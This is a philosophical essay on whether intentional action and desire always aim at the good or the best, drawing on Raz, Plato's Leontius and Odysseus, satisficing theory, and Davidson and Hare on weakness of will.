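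Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, argues that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and that their beliefs about the action lead them to start it and guide them until they finish. He infers that they must approve of the action in some way, and so believe that it has some value. They need not have this belief in mind at the time. In one of his examples, a man in the bath slaps the water and announces that he is a fish. The man would be puzzled to hear that he saw value in this, but Raz thinks that he did, because pretending is fun and nothing else explains his behaviour as well.

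Kieran Setiya disagrees, arguing that people who act for a reason need to be able to explain what they are doing but need not see anything in its favour. In an example that Orsi reports, a father runs out of a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. He can consistently say that the danger is the reason he is running but not a *good* reason to run.

Raz replies that an explanation must show why the agent decided to act when she could have resisted. If Jill kills Jim, her jealousy or a rush of blood to the head may explain how she lost control, but only her plan to inherit his money explains why she decided to kill him. The father in Setiya's example is in any case a weak counterexample to the guise of the good, because running will save his life. He can think saving his life is good and still think it comes nowhere near justifying what he does.

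A harder case is Warren Quinn's radio man, from "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Quinn concluded, much as Anscombe did, that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, and that a desire can make an action reasonable only if it involves seeing something good in the action. But if a desire is a disposition to act, as the most widely held theory says, then the man does want to turn on radios, and his desire takes no account at all of what is good.

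One could object that he is too strange to tell us anything about human beings, but Raz discusses more realistic cases. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, takes a tin of pickled gherkins from a supermarket. Jane, acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, takes a dress out of her wardrobe, puts it on, and puts it back again. Both women know what they are doing and control their movements, but neither sees any reason for what she is doing. People also stroke their hair or scratch at a table for no reason.

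Raz accepts that these people do not fit the guise of the good, but argues that they act intentionally only to a reduced degree. The hypnotist or the illness imposes a purpose on them from outside, and people who stroke their hair barely attend to it and would not mind if they failed. He therefore limits his thesis to actions that carry out an intention the agent could also have had at another time, such as an intention to fly to New York next week. Even then he allows exceptions, and he would distrust any theory of action without them.

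The optimising assumption is a claim about every intentional action, so its defender cannot treat Rachel as an exception. The defender must either deny that Rachel acts intentionally or say that Rachel thinks stealing the gherkins is best. Neither is easy to believe of someone who picks out a tin, takes it past the till and wishes that she didn't do such things.

### Urges and relief

Raz admits that one of his cases does not involve reduced intentionality. There has been a horrible accident outside Jamie's window. He cannot help the victims, and he knows that the sight will disgust him. He could resist his strong urge to look, but he goes to the window and looks. He says there is nothing good about looking.

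Raz thinks Jamie is not entirely honest with himself. Looking rids Jamie of the urge and of the tension of wondering what is out there, and it probably also gives him some pleasure he would rather not admit to. So he sees some good in looking, although he disapproves of it.

This may well be true of Jamie's action, but it cannot fully account for his urge. He can want relief from the urge only if he already has it, so the urge and the wish for relief are separate desires. The wish for relief depends on his thinking that relief would be good, and he would lose it if he came to believe that looking would only make things worse. Nothing in Raz's explanation suggests that the urge to look also depends on a belief about the good. Raz can accept this, because his thesis covers only intentions. He says that hunger, thirst and sexual desire do not arise from recognising the value of satisfying them,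 and that sometimes the only value in satisfying a desire is to be rid of it.

Colin's craving for whisky has the same structure. Most people in his position would expect some relief from a drink. If he drinks to get that relief, he acts on a good-dependent desire, even though the craving itself is good-independent. He is a clear counterexample to the guise of the good, as a thesis about action and belief, only if he drinks without expecting even relief. It is therefore easier to show that people *have* completely good-independent desires than that they act on them alone.

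### Spite and anger

Michael Stocker, in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), attacked the assumption that only the good attracts us. He argued that when people feel jealous, rejected or frustrated, they often want to harm someone. A man decides that if he can't have a woman, nobody will. Someone who has had a terrible day ruins what little he got done. According to Stocker, the harm itself attracts such people, and they do not think it is good or will lead to anything good.

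Boyle and Lavin (2010) reply in *Goodness and Desire* that Stocker is wrong to ask whether the agent thinks the *harm* is good, because the agent wants to perform an action, such as getting even. They argue that seeing an action as getting even means seeing it as good in at least one respect. If the victim has done nothing wrong, or if there is only "the day" to take revenge on, they say the agent is acting out a fantasy of revenge. They admit that sadism would need a different explanation, but they doubt that anyone wants to do harm without also wanting pleasure, power or something else from it.

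This is persuasive about revenge, where people do talk about what the other person deserves. It is more strained about the man who spoils his own work, since he may have a fantasy of revenge against the day, but he may also just feel like destroying something. Boyle and Lavin warn that examples cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what it is to desire something and to regard it as good. This is fair, but it makes it harder to say what *would* count against the guise of the good.

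The same difficulty arises with Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe suggested that Satan sees something good in his rebellion, namely the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. David Velleman complained that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan" who loves the good after all.

Rosalind Hursthouse's examples, in "Arational Actions" (1991), are more ordinary. In one, a woman in a wave of hatred tears at a photograph of another woman and gouges out the eyes. She knows this will not hurt her enemy. She acts intentionally, but Hursthouse argues that she does so because she is in the grip of the emotion, and not as a means to anything, even to expressing her hatred. Hursthouse was arguing against the theory that we can explain every intentional action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If she is right, the example is also a problem for the guise of the good,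 since the woman does not seem to tear the photograph because of anything good about tearing it.

Raz sees actions like this as another case of reduced intentionality, because the agent has less control over them than usual. As Orsi explains, Raz also points out that the agent *could* have chosen the action as a suitable way to express her rage, which distinguishes it from a mere compulsion. But this possibility does not show that she saw any good in what she did. Hursthouse's example therefore seems to me a stronger objection to the guise of the good than Stocker's. It is weaker as evidence of a desire that is completely independent of the good, because the woman's hatred may depend on believing that her enemy has wronged her. If she would lose the urge on learning otherwise, it is more like Daniel's wish to answer back than Colin's craving.

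### From some good to the best

Raz requires agents to *believe* that their actions have some value. Tenenbaum requires only that the object of a desire *appear* good, which it can do even when the person believes it isn't. Orsi illustrates the appeal of Tenenbaum's version with a smoker who judges smoking bad in every way, including the pleasure. If acting intentionally required her to believe that smoking was good in some way, she would not be smoking intentionally. Tenenbaum's version avoids this conclusion because the cigarette can still look good to her.

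An appearance of goodness may also require less of infants and animals, which seem to have desires but no concept of value. Tenenbaum suggests that goodness need not be part of what a desire represents, just as someone can believe that it is raining without also thinking that this is true. Still, he thinks that saying "I want to use eye drops, but there is nothing good about using them" is as paradoxical as saying "I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining". Amir Saemi's "Aiming at the Good" (2015) likewise defends a version of the view that includes animals and allows that people can do what they recognise as bad.

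Tenenbaum's comparison works better for considered wishes than for cravings. When an addict says "I crave it, and there is nothing good about it", we understand her and recognise the predicament.

Bernard Williams thought that even ordinary desires need not present their objects as good. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, reconstructs his argument that thinking a thing good takes a further step beyond wanting it. To call something good is to suggest that other people could recognise it as good, or at least that it serves one's own longer-term interests, and many immediate wants involve neither thought. Williams also imagined someone who places all the value in her life in the satisfaction of one desire, as a composer might with her wish to finish a symphony. She could surely still want a sandwich. If wanting something always meant valuing it, this would be impossible, because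 she would then value the sandwich too.

Orsi argues that Tenenbaum's appeal to appearances does not save the guise of the good from Williams's objection. But the sandwich example, at least, does not seem to rule out that appeal, since a sandwich might look good to the composer for a moment without her placing any of the value of her life in it.

Even if all these replies succeed, they establish only that people see *some* good in whatever they want or intentionally do. Raz says that people may act even when "convinced that they are acting for the lesser good". One of his examples is a man with a sweet tooth who has already eaten plenty of chocolate and takes another piece, knowing that it will make him feel sick. The man sees some good in the chocolate, so he conforms to the guise of the good. If he also thinks that it would be better to stop, he violates the optimising assumption.

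The appeal to appearances moves the guise of the good even further from the optimising assumption. Tenenbaum can explain the smoker's desire only because appearances can stay the same when beliefs change, whereas an optimising desire would change with those beliefs.

The man with the chocolate remains a counterexample to the optimising assumption even if we exclude Rachel and the radio man on the grounds that their actions are not fully intentional. He knows what he is doing, attends to it, could stop, and can say what he likes about it. To exclude him too, a defender would have to claim that nobody acts fully intentionally unless they judge the action best, which is the point in dispute.

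Some versions of the guise of the good come close to the optimising assumption. Davidson seems to have regarded intentions as unconditional judgements in favour of an action. Orsi reports that Tenenbaum regards them as judgements about what one ought to do, although Tenenbaum thinks that desires are only appearances. On such a view, someone who intends to take the chocolate has already judged in favour of taking it, whatever else attracts her. But as Orsi notes, it is then hard to see how she could ever intend to act against her better judgement. A philosopher who bases the optimising assumption on such a view has to explain what is happening when people seem to do this.

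## Can a desire depend on the good without aiming at the best?

A man who takes another chocolate against his better judgement may see some good in it, but his craving might not depend on seeing any. People get angry, by contrast, because they believe something is unfair or insulting, yet they may stay angry after deciding it would be best to let the matter rest. Plato assigned anger, shame and the love of honour to a third part of the soul, between reason and appetite. Translators call it the spirited part, from the Greek *thumos* (spirit or temper).

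### Odysseus and the maids

In Book 20 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has come home disguised as a beggar. Lying awake in his hall, he hears his maids laughing as they go off to sleep with the suitors who have taken over his house. He wonders whether to kill the maids at once or let them go to the suitors one last time. Homer compares his growling heart to a dog standing over her puppies when she sees a stranger. Odysseus strikes his chest and tells his heart to endure, as it once endured worse from the Cyclops.

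Plato quotes this scene in Book 4 of the *Republic* as evidence that anger is distinct from reason. The argument has the same form as the one about thirst, because Odysseus both wants to punish the maids at once and opposes doing so. Singpurwalla, in *Plato and Tripartition of Soul*, suggests that Odysseus holds back because he judges it best overall not to act on his anger yet. Plato adds that small children and animals get angry although they cannot reason.

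Anger seems to require an opinion about justice, whereas thirst does not seem to require any opinion about drink. Plato describes a wronged man who stays angry through hunger and cold. He also describes a man of good character who knows he has wronged someone, and who does not get angry when that person makes him go hungry or cold in return, because he thinks he deserves it. The discomfort is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the men's beliefs about who is in the right.

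This belief doesn't compare one course of action with another. Singpurwalla describes an interpretation on which spirited desires come from a quick and partial assessment of the situation, whereas the desires of reason follow an assessment of everything relevant. Odysseus, for example, concludes that he should stop the insult rather than ignore it, and also that his revenge will be more effective if he waits, as Singpurwalla points out in *Why Spirit Is the Natural Ally of Reason*. His anger reflects the first conclusion but not the second. It would presumably vanish if he learned that the maids were only helping to trap the suitors, but it does not turn into a desire to wait when he sees that waiting is better.

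Aristotle describes anger in much the same way in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that anger listens to reason but mishears it, like hasty servants who run off before hearing the whole order, or dogs that bark at a knock before finding out whether it is a friend. When reason or imagination presents something as an insult, the angry person boils over at once, as if he had concluded that such a thing must be fought.

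The dog and the servant make different mistakes. The dog barks before checking who is at the door, and would stop if it saw a friend. The servant has heard a real instruction, but only part of it. If we think of Odysseus's judgement as an order to punish the maids later, his anger is like a servant who runs off before hearing the word "later". Anger can therefore rest on a true belief about what is good or fair and still not aim at the best.

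Aristotle thinks losing one's temper is less disgraceful than giving in to appetite, because an angry person is in a way obeying reason, while appetite needs only the information that something is pleasant. The contrast may be smaller than he suggests, because if pleasure is good, an appetite that responds to this information also depends on a belief about something good. Still, the angry person thinks that an insult *calls for* a response, whereas someone who hears that a cake is delicious need not think that anything calls for eating it.

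Some anger outlasts the belief that caused it. Daniel calmed down when he learned that his colleague's remark was about somebody else, but another man might stay angry. In Book 10 of the *Republic*, Plato compares such conflicts to optical illusions, such as a stick that still looks bent in water to someone who has worked out that it is straight. According to Singpurwalla, Plato thinks that spirit and appetite both form beliefs from how things appear, and that only reason checks appearances by measuring and calculating. On this reading, one part of the angry man's soul still believes that his colleague insulted him. His anger depends on that belief and not on his considered opinion, so if the considered opinion is the one that matters, his anger no longer depends on the good.

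### What does the spirited part aim at?

Scholars disagree about what unites anger, shame and the love of victory, which Plato attributes to spirit. *Defending One's Own* (Rothschild 2024) reviews the main proposals. One is that spirit is simply a desire for other people's praise. But Plato thinks spirit leads to virtue more readily than appetite does, and it is hard to see why acting well for praise would be better than acting well to avoid going hungry. In a more popular version, people begin by caring what others think and then absorb their standards, so they feel ashamed even when nobody is watching. Rothschild objects that people can absorb almost any standard this way, whereas Plato gives spirit specific aims, such as winning.

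Other scholars take spirit to be a desire for self-esteem, especially for being better than others. This explains the love of victory, but ambition can also ruin people, so it is unclear why Plato calls spirit the natural ally of reason. Others say that spirit is attracted to what is fine or noble. Rothschild thinks this makes spirit too good, because someone who reliably loved what was noble would need no supervision, yet Plato warns that spirit turns savage without it. Rothschild proposes instead that spirit is the impulse to defend what is one's own, which can hold a person together but always tends towards violence. Homer's dog with her puppies fits this reading well.

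Singpurwalla agrees that spirit aims at being fine, but argues that being fine means living up to one's own reasoned views despite temptation. She points out that Plato calls spirit the natural ally of reason unless a bad upbringing has corrupted it. This implies that education can spoil the alliance but need not create it, which is hard to explain if people get their idea of the fine entirely from society.

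Singpurwalla's reading would bring spirited desires close to optimising ones. A woman who takes pride in self-control will want to wait once she decides that waiting is best, and to act once she decides to act. Odysseus is an awkward case for this reading. Singpurwalla replies that he has also judged that he should stop the maids' behaviour, and that he does in the end hold back. But he still wants to strike while he judges it best to wait, and he would not want this if his desire were an optimising one.

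Rothschild's reading has the opposite problem. A dog can defend her puppies without thinking they are good, so a desire to defend one's own might not depend on the good at all. But in adult humans the desire does seem to depend on the good, since the man who accepts a just punishment stops defending himself when he thinks he deserves it.

On any of these readings, Odysseus has a desire that does not follow his judgement of what is best, but he does not act on it that night. When other people do lash out against their better judgement, a defender of the optimising assumption can say that they lost control. People who calmly choose less than the best and see nothing wrong with that would be harder to explain away.

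### Being content with enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), he argued that real people lack the information and computing power that economists' models of maximisation require. In one of his examples, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and sells to a buyer who meets it. Simon called such a standard an aspiration level, which tends to rise if good options are easy to find and fall if they are not.

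In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that seems nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser continues to the end of the counter, or until she runs out of time, and then takes the best meal she has seen. They may choose the same meal, but for different reasons. Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. Someone who would be satisfied with nothing less than becoming a millionaire by thirty could be a satisficer without being moderate.

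In "Satisficing Consequentialism" (1984) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), Michael Slote made the more radical claim that people can rationally turn down something better even when it has no drawbacks. In one of his examples, a person at work has had a good lunch and is not hungry, but would enjoy one of the free snacks in a fridge beside the desk. The person declines because they feel fine as they are, not because of their weight or their work. In another, a man selling his house accepts the first good offer, although he could wait a few days for a higher one without any risk or anxiety. In a third, a woman wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but has no wish to be the best lawyer she can be.

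If Slote describes these people correctly, they have good-dependent non-optimising desires and act on them. The seller wants to accept the offer because it is a good one, and he would lose that desire if he found out that the price was poor. He realises that waiting would probably bring him more, but this doesn't make him want to wait, and unlike Odysseus he feels no conflict.

Thomas Hurka argues in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* that the appeal of satisficing depends on the kind of good. He finds it very attractive to stop at a fixed level of a subjective good, such as happiness, and he thinks many of Slote's examples illustrate this. It would be much stranger for a surgeon to save only one of a patient's eyes when an equally easy operation would save both, on the grounds that one eye is enough.

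### Can it be rational to take the worse option?

Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in 1984, objected that whatever makes one option better than another is also a reason to choose it. Schmidtz makes the same point with a seller who receives simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000 and prefers the larger. She cannot justify taking the smaller by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger is satisfactory too.

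In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum turns this into a dilemma. If a shopper may always choose anything that is good enough, then she may buy the worse of two ice creams even when they have the same price and are equally fattening, which seems absurd. It is more plausible that she may settle for less in special circumstances. For example, if she has already bought the worse ice cream when a delivery of the better one arrives, she can reasonably decide not to go back for a refund. But a maximiser can easily explain this decision. The better ice cream is not worth the trouble, so keeping the worse one is best once we count everything she cares about.

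Slote replied that rational people don't always need a reason to choose one thing over another. Someone may take a blouse from her wardrobe without being able to say why she chose that one. Schmidtz accepts the example but not the conclusion. If she is late for a train, it makes sense to leave the choice of blouse to impulse, because looking for the best one would waste time. This doesn't make it rational to choose a blouse she recognises as clearly worse.

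*We Are Optimizers* gives a better reply on behalf of Moe, who accepts an offer although another is 20 per cent higher. Moe may agree that more money is better, other things being equal, without agreeing that it gives him a better reason to choose the higher offer. Anyone who equates the better price with the better reason has assumed that satisficing is irrational, which is what Pettit needed to prove.

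This shows that Moe is not contradicting himself, but he still has to explain why he cares about the price only up to a certain level. He might say that he wants just enough to buy a cottage and has no use for the rest. In that case the higher offer is not better in any way that matters to him, so he has not chosen something he thinks worse. But if he thinks the extra money would make his life better, his indifference to it remains puzzling. Slote later changed his views on satisficing.

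The optimising assumption is about what people do, so if Moe knowingly takes the worse offer, he is a counterexample even if his choice is irrational. Pettit's objection still matters, because it is hard to believe that someone has made a choice when we can't see why it would appeal to him. If a man took the lower of two offers and gave no reason, we would probably suspect that he disliked the other buyer.

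### Settling in one area for the sake of a whole life

Schmidtz thinks satisficing usually makes sense when we look beyond the choice at hand. A *local* optimum is the best result in one area of life, such as housing, and a *global* optimum is the best result for one's life as a whole. Someone who insists on the best possible house may spend so long looking that her work and family suffer. If she takes a satisfactory house and stops looking, she settles locally to do better globally. The same is true of a person who stops looking for a better spouse, because some of the rewards of marriage come only with commitment.

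Moderate ambitions can have a similar justification. The woman who wants to be as good a lawyer as her mother may want time for her children, or may find that a definite goal helps her more than the vague aim of being the best lawyer she can be. Slote would say that some people have modest ambitions without any such reason. Schmidtz replies that these ambitions may feel sensible to us, but we have not explained why they are rational until we can say what they contribute to the person's life.

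A person who settles for the reasons Schmidtz describes is not a counterexample to the optimising assumption. She thinks a better house probably exists, but she doesn't think it would be better to keep looking for it.

### When satisficing is optimising in disguise

In a simple model, an optimiser can look exactly like someone who just wants enough. Priya is selling a painting and wants to make as much as possible after costs. She receives one offer at a time, and every price from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each further offer costs her 2 to get, and she has no deadline.

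Suppose that her current offer is *r*. The chance that the next one will be higher is (100 − *r*)/100. If it is higher, it will on average be higher by (100 − *r*)/2. Her expected gain from one more look is therefore:

(100 − *r*)/100 × (100 − *r*)/2 = (100 − *r*)²/200

Another look is worth its cost if this gain is more than 2. The gain equals 2 when (100 − *r*)² = 400, or *r* = 80. If her current offer is 70, another look has an expected gain of 4.5, so she should continue. If it is 90, the expected gain is only 0.5, so she should accept.

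She needs to consider only one look at a time because the costs and the range of offers never change. If it isn't worth looking once more for the sake of improving on 80, it won't become worthwhile later. We can check the answer by comparing the average results of different policies, counting the cost of every look including the first:

| Accept the first offer of at least | Average price accepted | Average number of looks | Average cost of looking | Average amount left |
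|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 5 | 75 |
| 70 | 85 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 20 | 75 |

The best policy leaves her with an average of 80, so a new search is worth 80 to her. Her threshold is therefore 80, and she should refuse any offer below that and accept any offer above it.

Sam is selling a similar painting. He needs 80 to pay off a debt and doesn't care about getting more. Like Priya, he refuses 76 and accepts 83, so an observer who saw only these decisions could not tell them apart. The difference would appear if their circumstances changed:

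- If the cost of each look fell to 0.5, Priya's threshold would rise to 90. If it rose to 8, her threshold would fall to 60. Sam would still want 80.
- If someone offered Priya a free look while she held an offer of 83, she would take it. Sam would not bother.
- If offers of 83 and 95 arrived together, Priya would take the 95. Sam would be happy with either.

The change in costs is the least reliable of these tests. Simon's satisficers also raise and lower their standards as good options become easier or harder to find, so a change in standards does not prove that someone is optimising. The free look is a better test, because someone who wants as much as possible has no reason to refuse it.

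Priya's desire to accept 83 is an optimising desire, since it depends on her belief that accepting is better than continuing and would disappear if she learned that looking was free. Sam's desire depends only on his belief that 83 is enough. The question is whether real people who say "that's good enough" are more like Priya or more like Sam.

Schmidtz doubts that most of them can be making Priya's calculation. To find her threshold, she had to know how likely each offer was and what each look would cost. People buying toothpaste don't know the chance of finding a better brand, and it would be silly to investigate. They could look for the ideal moment to stop looking, but that would be another search, and they would need to know when to stop that one too. At some point they have to settle for a rule that seems good enough.

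This shows that satisficers need not calculate an optimum, but it doesn't show that their desires are like Sam's. A shopper may follow a simple rule because she believes it is the best way to choose toothpaste. If she would give up the rule once she learned that another served her better, her desire to follow it is optimising, even though she has never worked out a threshold.

### When no option is best

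An optimising desire follows a judgement about what is best, but sometimes no option is best. Schmidtz borrows an example from John Pollock, in which an immortal man owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving. On any given day, he would do better to wait another day, but if he always waits, he never drinks it. He may sensibly decide to drink it on New Year's Eve, but he cannot think that this is the best day, since the next day would be better.

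Schmidtz points out that the man can still think it best to pick *some* day rather than wait for ever. That belief explains why he picks a day, but not why he picks New Year's Eve. When he opens the bottle, he intentionally does something he believes is worse than waiting until tomorrow.

People often face options that they cannot rank. Joseph Raz, in "Incommensurability and Agency" (1997), distinguishes two conceptions of how reasons work. On what he calls the rationalist conception, reasons require people to take the best-supported option. On the classical conception, which he defends, reasons make options *eligible*. They show that an option is worth choosing, and a person may choose any option whose supporting reasons are not defeated by stronger ones. Raz thinks that several options usually remain eligible and that reason does not rank them.

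Consider Leila, who can train as a cellist or as a nurse. She sees good reasons for each career and doesn't think either is better. She also doesn't think they are exactly equal, because then a slightly higher salary for nurses would make nursing the better choice, and she doesn't think it would. She chooses the cello. She could explain what is worthwhile about a life in music, and she would lose interest if she stopped believing it. But she couldn't honestly say she chose it because it was better than nursing.

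Pettit's objection does not apply to Leila, because she has not chosen anything she thinks worse. A defender of the optimising assumption could therefore retreat to the weaker claim that people never choose an option while believing that another is better. Leila's choice is consistent with this claim. But the defender would have given up the idea that a person's desire follows her judgement of what is best, since Leila's judgement would have fitted wanting either career. Raz says that in such cases the will settles the matter. Leila's reasons explain why music was worth choosing, but not why she preferred it to nursing.

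### Projects without a best step

Tenenbaum thinks people have to settle for good enough in nearly everything they do, and not just because they have modest tastes or too little time to calculate. Most of our ends are vague, and we pursue them through many small actions. Someone baking a cake takes breaks and answers the door, and has no exact idea of how large the cake should be or how long to spend on it. Mary, in another of his examples, wants to run a marathon but has not decided which one. She cannot put it off for ever, but there is no particular date by which she must have run it.

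Suppose that Mary is training for a marathon and runs before work. On any given morning, she could stay in bed without affecting whether she will complete the marathon, and she would enjoy the rest. If she compares only the results of running and not running that day, staying in bed is always better. But if she stays in bed *every* morning, she will never be fit enough. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum argues that people can therefore be irrational over a long period without being irrational at any particular moment. Mary could fail through a series of lie-ins, none of which was a mistake on its own. She can also succeed by running often enough, even if running was not the best thing to do on any of those mornings.

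The natural reply is that Mary should choose between whole training plans, not single mornings, and perhaps the best plan is to run on 140 of the next 200. Tenenbaum answers that her end is too vague to determine such a number. If 140 runs would be enough, so would 139, and she would gain an extra morning in bed. The same goes for 138 and so on, although at some point she will clearly be doing too little. In cases like this, he says, maximising is impossible, not just difficult, so a rational person has to be guided by what is good enough.

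A maximiser could object that every missed run slightly reduces Mary's chance of finishing, so the best plan would be to skip runs only until another morning in bed is no longer worth the added risk. This would work if Mary had a definite view of how much risk an hour's sleep was worth. Some professional athletes may come close to having such a view, but most people who take up running do not, and it isn't obvious that having one would make them more rational.

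Mary gets up to run on a wet Tuesday because she is training for a marathon and thinks running one is worthwhile. If she stopped believing that, she would stay in bed. But she need not believe that running on Tuesday is better than resting that day and running on Wednesday.

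## Can people act against their own judgement of what is best?

In Book 4 of the *Republic*, Socrates tells of Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from its port when he saw corpses lying near the public executioner. He wanted to look at them, but he was also disgusted and turned away. He struggled with himself for a while and covered his face. Finally his desire overpowered him, and he ran towards the bodies with his eyes wide open, cursing them and telling them to take their fill of the fine sight.

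Leontius seems to do what he thinks he should not do. Philosophers use the term akrasia, or weakness of will, for acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. Socrates denied in the *Protagoras* that this ever happens. A single genuine case would refute the optimising assumption.

### What did Leontius think as he looked?

Bobonich's *Agency in Plato's Republic* distinguishes strict akrasia, in which a person does one thing while still believing that another is better, from two weaker kinds. In the first, a desire temporarily changes a person's mind, so she does what she then thinks best and regrets it once her earlier opinion returns. In the second, she acts so impulsively that she never forms an opinion about what is best.

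Bobonich thinks that Leontius is strictly akratic. Plato does not say what Leontius's reason judged, so Bobonich infers it from the passage:

- Leontius struggles for some time, so he is not acting on impulse before he can form an opinion.
- He calls his eyes *kakodaimon*, or wretched, which is the opposite of *eudaimon*, or happy. It is reason's job to judge what is good for each part of the soul, so his reason still condemns looking while he looks.
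- After telling the story, Socrates still has to prove that the spirited part of the soul is different from reason, and he uses Odysseus and the maids to do it. If Leontius's reason had approved of looking, even briefly, while his disgust did not, Socrates would already have had his proof.
- Socrates adds that we often see desires force someone "contrary to calculation", and that the person's spirit then takes the side of reason.

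Bobonich also points to Plato's *Phaedrus*, probably written at about the same time, in which a black horse representing appetite drags the rest of the soul towards a beautiful boy against its will. He notes that Aristotle, in discussing the denial of akrasia, attributes it to Socrates and does not say that Plato agreed.

In *Akrasia and the Rule of Appetite in Plato's Protagoras and Republic*, Wilburn reports that Gabriela Carone reads the story differently. She thinks desire overpowers Leontius by weakening his reason until it adopts appetite's opinion, so when he looks, he believes that looking is best.

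Wilburn is more cautious than Carone, but he doubts that Plato divided the soul in order to explain akrasia. Two parts would have been enough for that, and Plato has three. Socrates also never gives a clear example of akrasia. When he describes the thirsty people and Odysseus, reason takes part in the conflict and wins. Appetite wins in Leontius, but Socrates doesn't mention reason there. Elsewhere in the *Republic*, when appetite "enslaves" reason, it changes what the person values. The money-loving man of Book 8 does not pursue profit against his better judgement, because his reason now only works out how to make more money. Wilburn suggests that Leontius's desire may have clouded his mind so much that, when he looked, he had no opinion about whether he should.

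Bobonich's argument about the order of the proofs is strong against Carone, since on her reading Leontius's reason sides with appetite while his disgust does not. It is weaker against Wilburn, because if reason fell silent, it would not conflict with anything. But Leontius's curse makes that silence harder to believe, since he seems to think badly of what he is doing while he does it. Wilburn could attribute the curse to spirit alone, and he claims only that the text permits his reading.

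Wilburn's suggestion would not support the optimising assumption even if it were correct, because if Leontius had no view about what was best, his desire to look cannot have followed one. Of these readings, only Carone's treats his desire as optimising.

*Akrasia in the Protagoras and the Republic* argues instead that Plato still thought of desires as beliefs about value, and gave up only the assumption that nobody can have contradictory preferences at the same time. Leontius could then believe both that looking was better and that it was worse, so whatever he did would go against one of his beliefs.

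Whether people can act against their own judgement of what is best depends largely on whether their desire for what seems best has to be stronger than any other. Socrates compares desires to a stream, which runs more weakly in one channel when some of its water flows into another. Wilburn infers that appetite cannot become strong without weakening reason. Bobonich replies that the comparison describes a person's desires in general, whereas the outcome of a particular conflict depends only on the desires involved in it. For example, a man who devotes his life to honour may still, on one evening, want a drink more than he wants the small amount of honour he will lose by having it.

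### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson addressed the same question in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains, he found three claims plausible that seem impossible to hold together:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she does either of them intentionally.
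2. If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes act against their better judgement.

The first two imply that nobody freely does what they judge to be worse. Davidson admitted that he could not prove the third, but he thought it "absolutely certain".

The second principle applies the optimising assumption to desire. It requires the agent's strongest desire to follow their judgement, but other desires need not. Daniel may still feel like answering the insult at once, provided that his desire to wait is stronger. The first principle then extends the claim from desire to action.

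Davidson tried to keep all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. Suppose that it is midnight, and Hannah, who has to get up at six, is deciding whether to watch another episode of a series. Her reasoning might go like this:

- Given how early I have to get up, going to bed is better.
- Given how the last episode ended, watching another is better.
- Given everything I can think of, going to bed is better.
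- Going to bed is better.

The first three judgements are *conditional*, because each ranks the options in light of certain considerations. The last is *unconditional* and does not follow logically from the third, even though the third takes everything into account. Similarly, a detective may admit that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it.

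According to Davidson, a weak-willed person makes the third judgement but not the fourth. His second principle is about unconditional judgements, so it allows Hannah to want the episode more. She does not contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do whatever you judge best on the basis of all available reasons. She has a reason to watch, because she wants to know what happens, but she has no reason to watch *given* that she thinks it would be better, all things considered, to go to bed.

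Most later philosophers think this leaves out the most important cases. Michael Bratman describes a depressed man who is deep into a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, he answers, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Unlike the detective who has yet to name a culprit, this man seems to have concluded without qualification that drinking is worse, and he is drinking anyway. If so, Davidson's second principle is false. Davidson can save it only by insisting that the man has not really reached that conclusion, which is close to what Socrates would have said.

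### Can a judgement fail to move someone?

R. M. Hare had defended a view even closer to that of Socrates in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He argued that a judgement such as "I ought to go to bed" serves to guide conduct. Anyone who sincerely accepts it must therefore accept the command "Let me go to bed", and accepting a command addressed to oneself means obeying it if one can. On this view, if Hannah stays up, either she is psychologically unable to stop watching or she does not really think that she ought to stop. When she says she ought to, she may mean only that most people would say so.

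People who seem to act against their own judgement are sometimes unable to stop themselves, and sometimes don't sincerely hold that judgement, but these explanations are unlikely to cover every case. J. L. Austin imagined a college dinner where there is one portion of ice cream per person and he takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. A diner like this could easily stop, and he may sincerely believe that he should.

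Hare had a good reply to anyone who thinks that judgements of what is best have no special connection with action. If that were true, doing what one thinks worst would be no stranger than noticing the roundest stone nearby and picking up a different one, and it plainly is stranger. But we can explain this by supposing that people's judgements *usually* determine what they do, which is also why they bother to deliberate. The optimising assumption requires the stronger claim that their judgements always determine what they do.

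Alfred Mele holds that a desire's strength can be out of proportion to the value the agent sees in its object, for instance because the reward is close at hand. Critics object that someone moved by such a desire seems to be at the mercy of an alien force, and so not to be acting freely. But people can act on desires they could have resisted. Austin's diner would presumably have put the second portion back if a colleague had asked for it, and Hannah would have turned off the television if her neighbour had complained about the noise.

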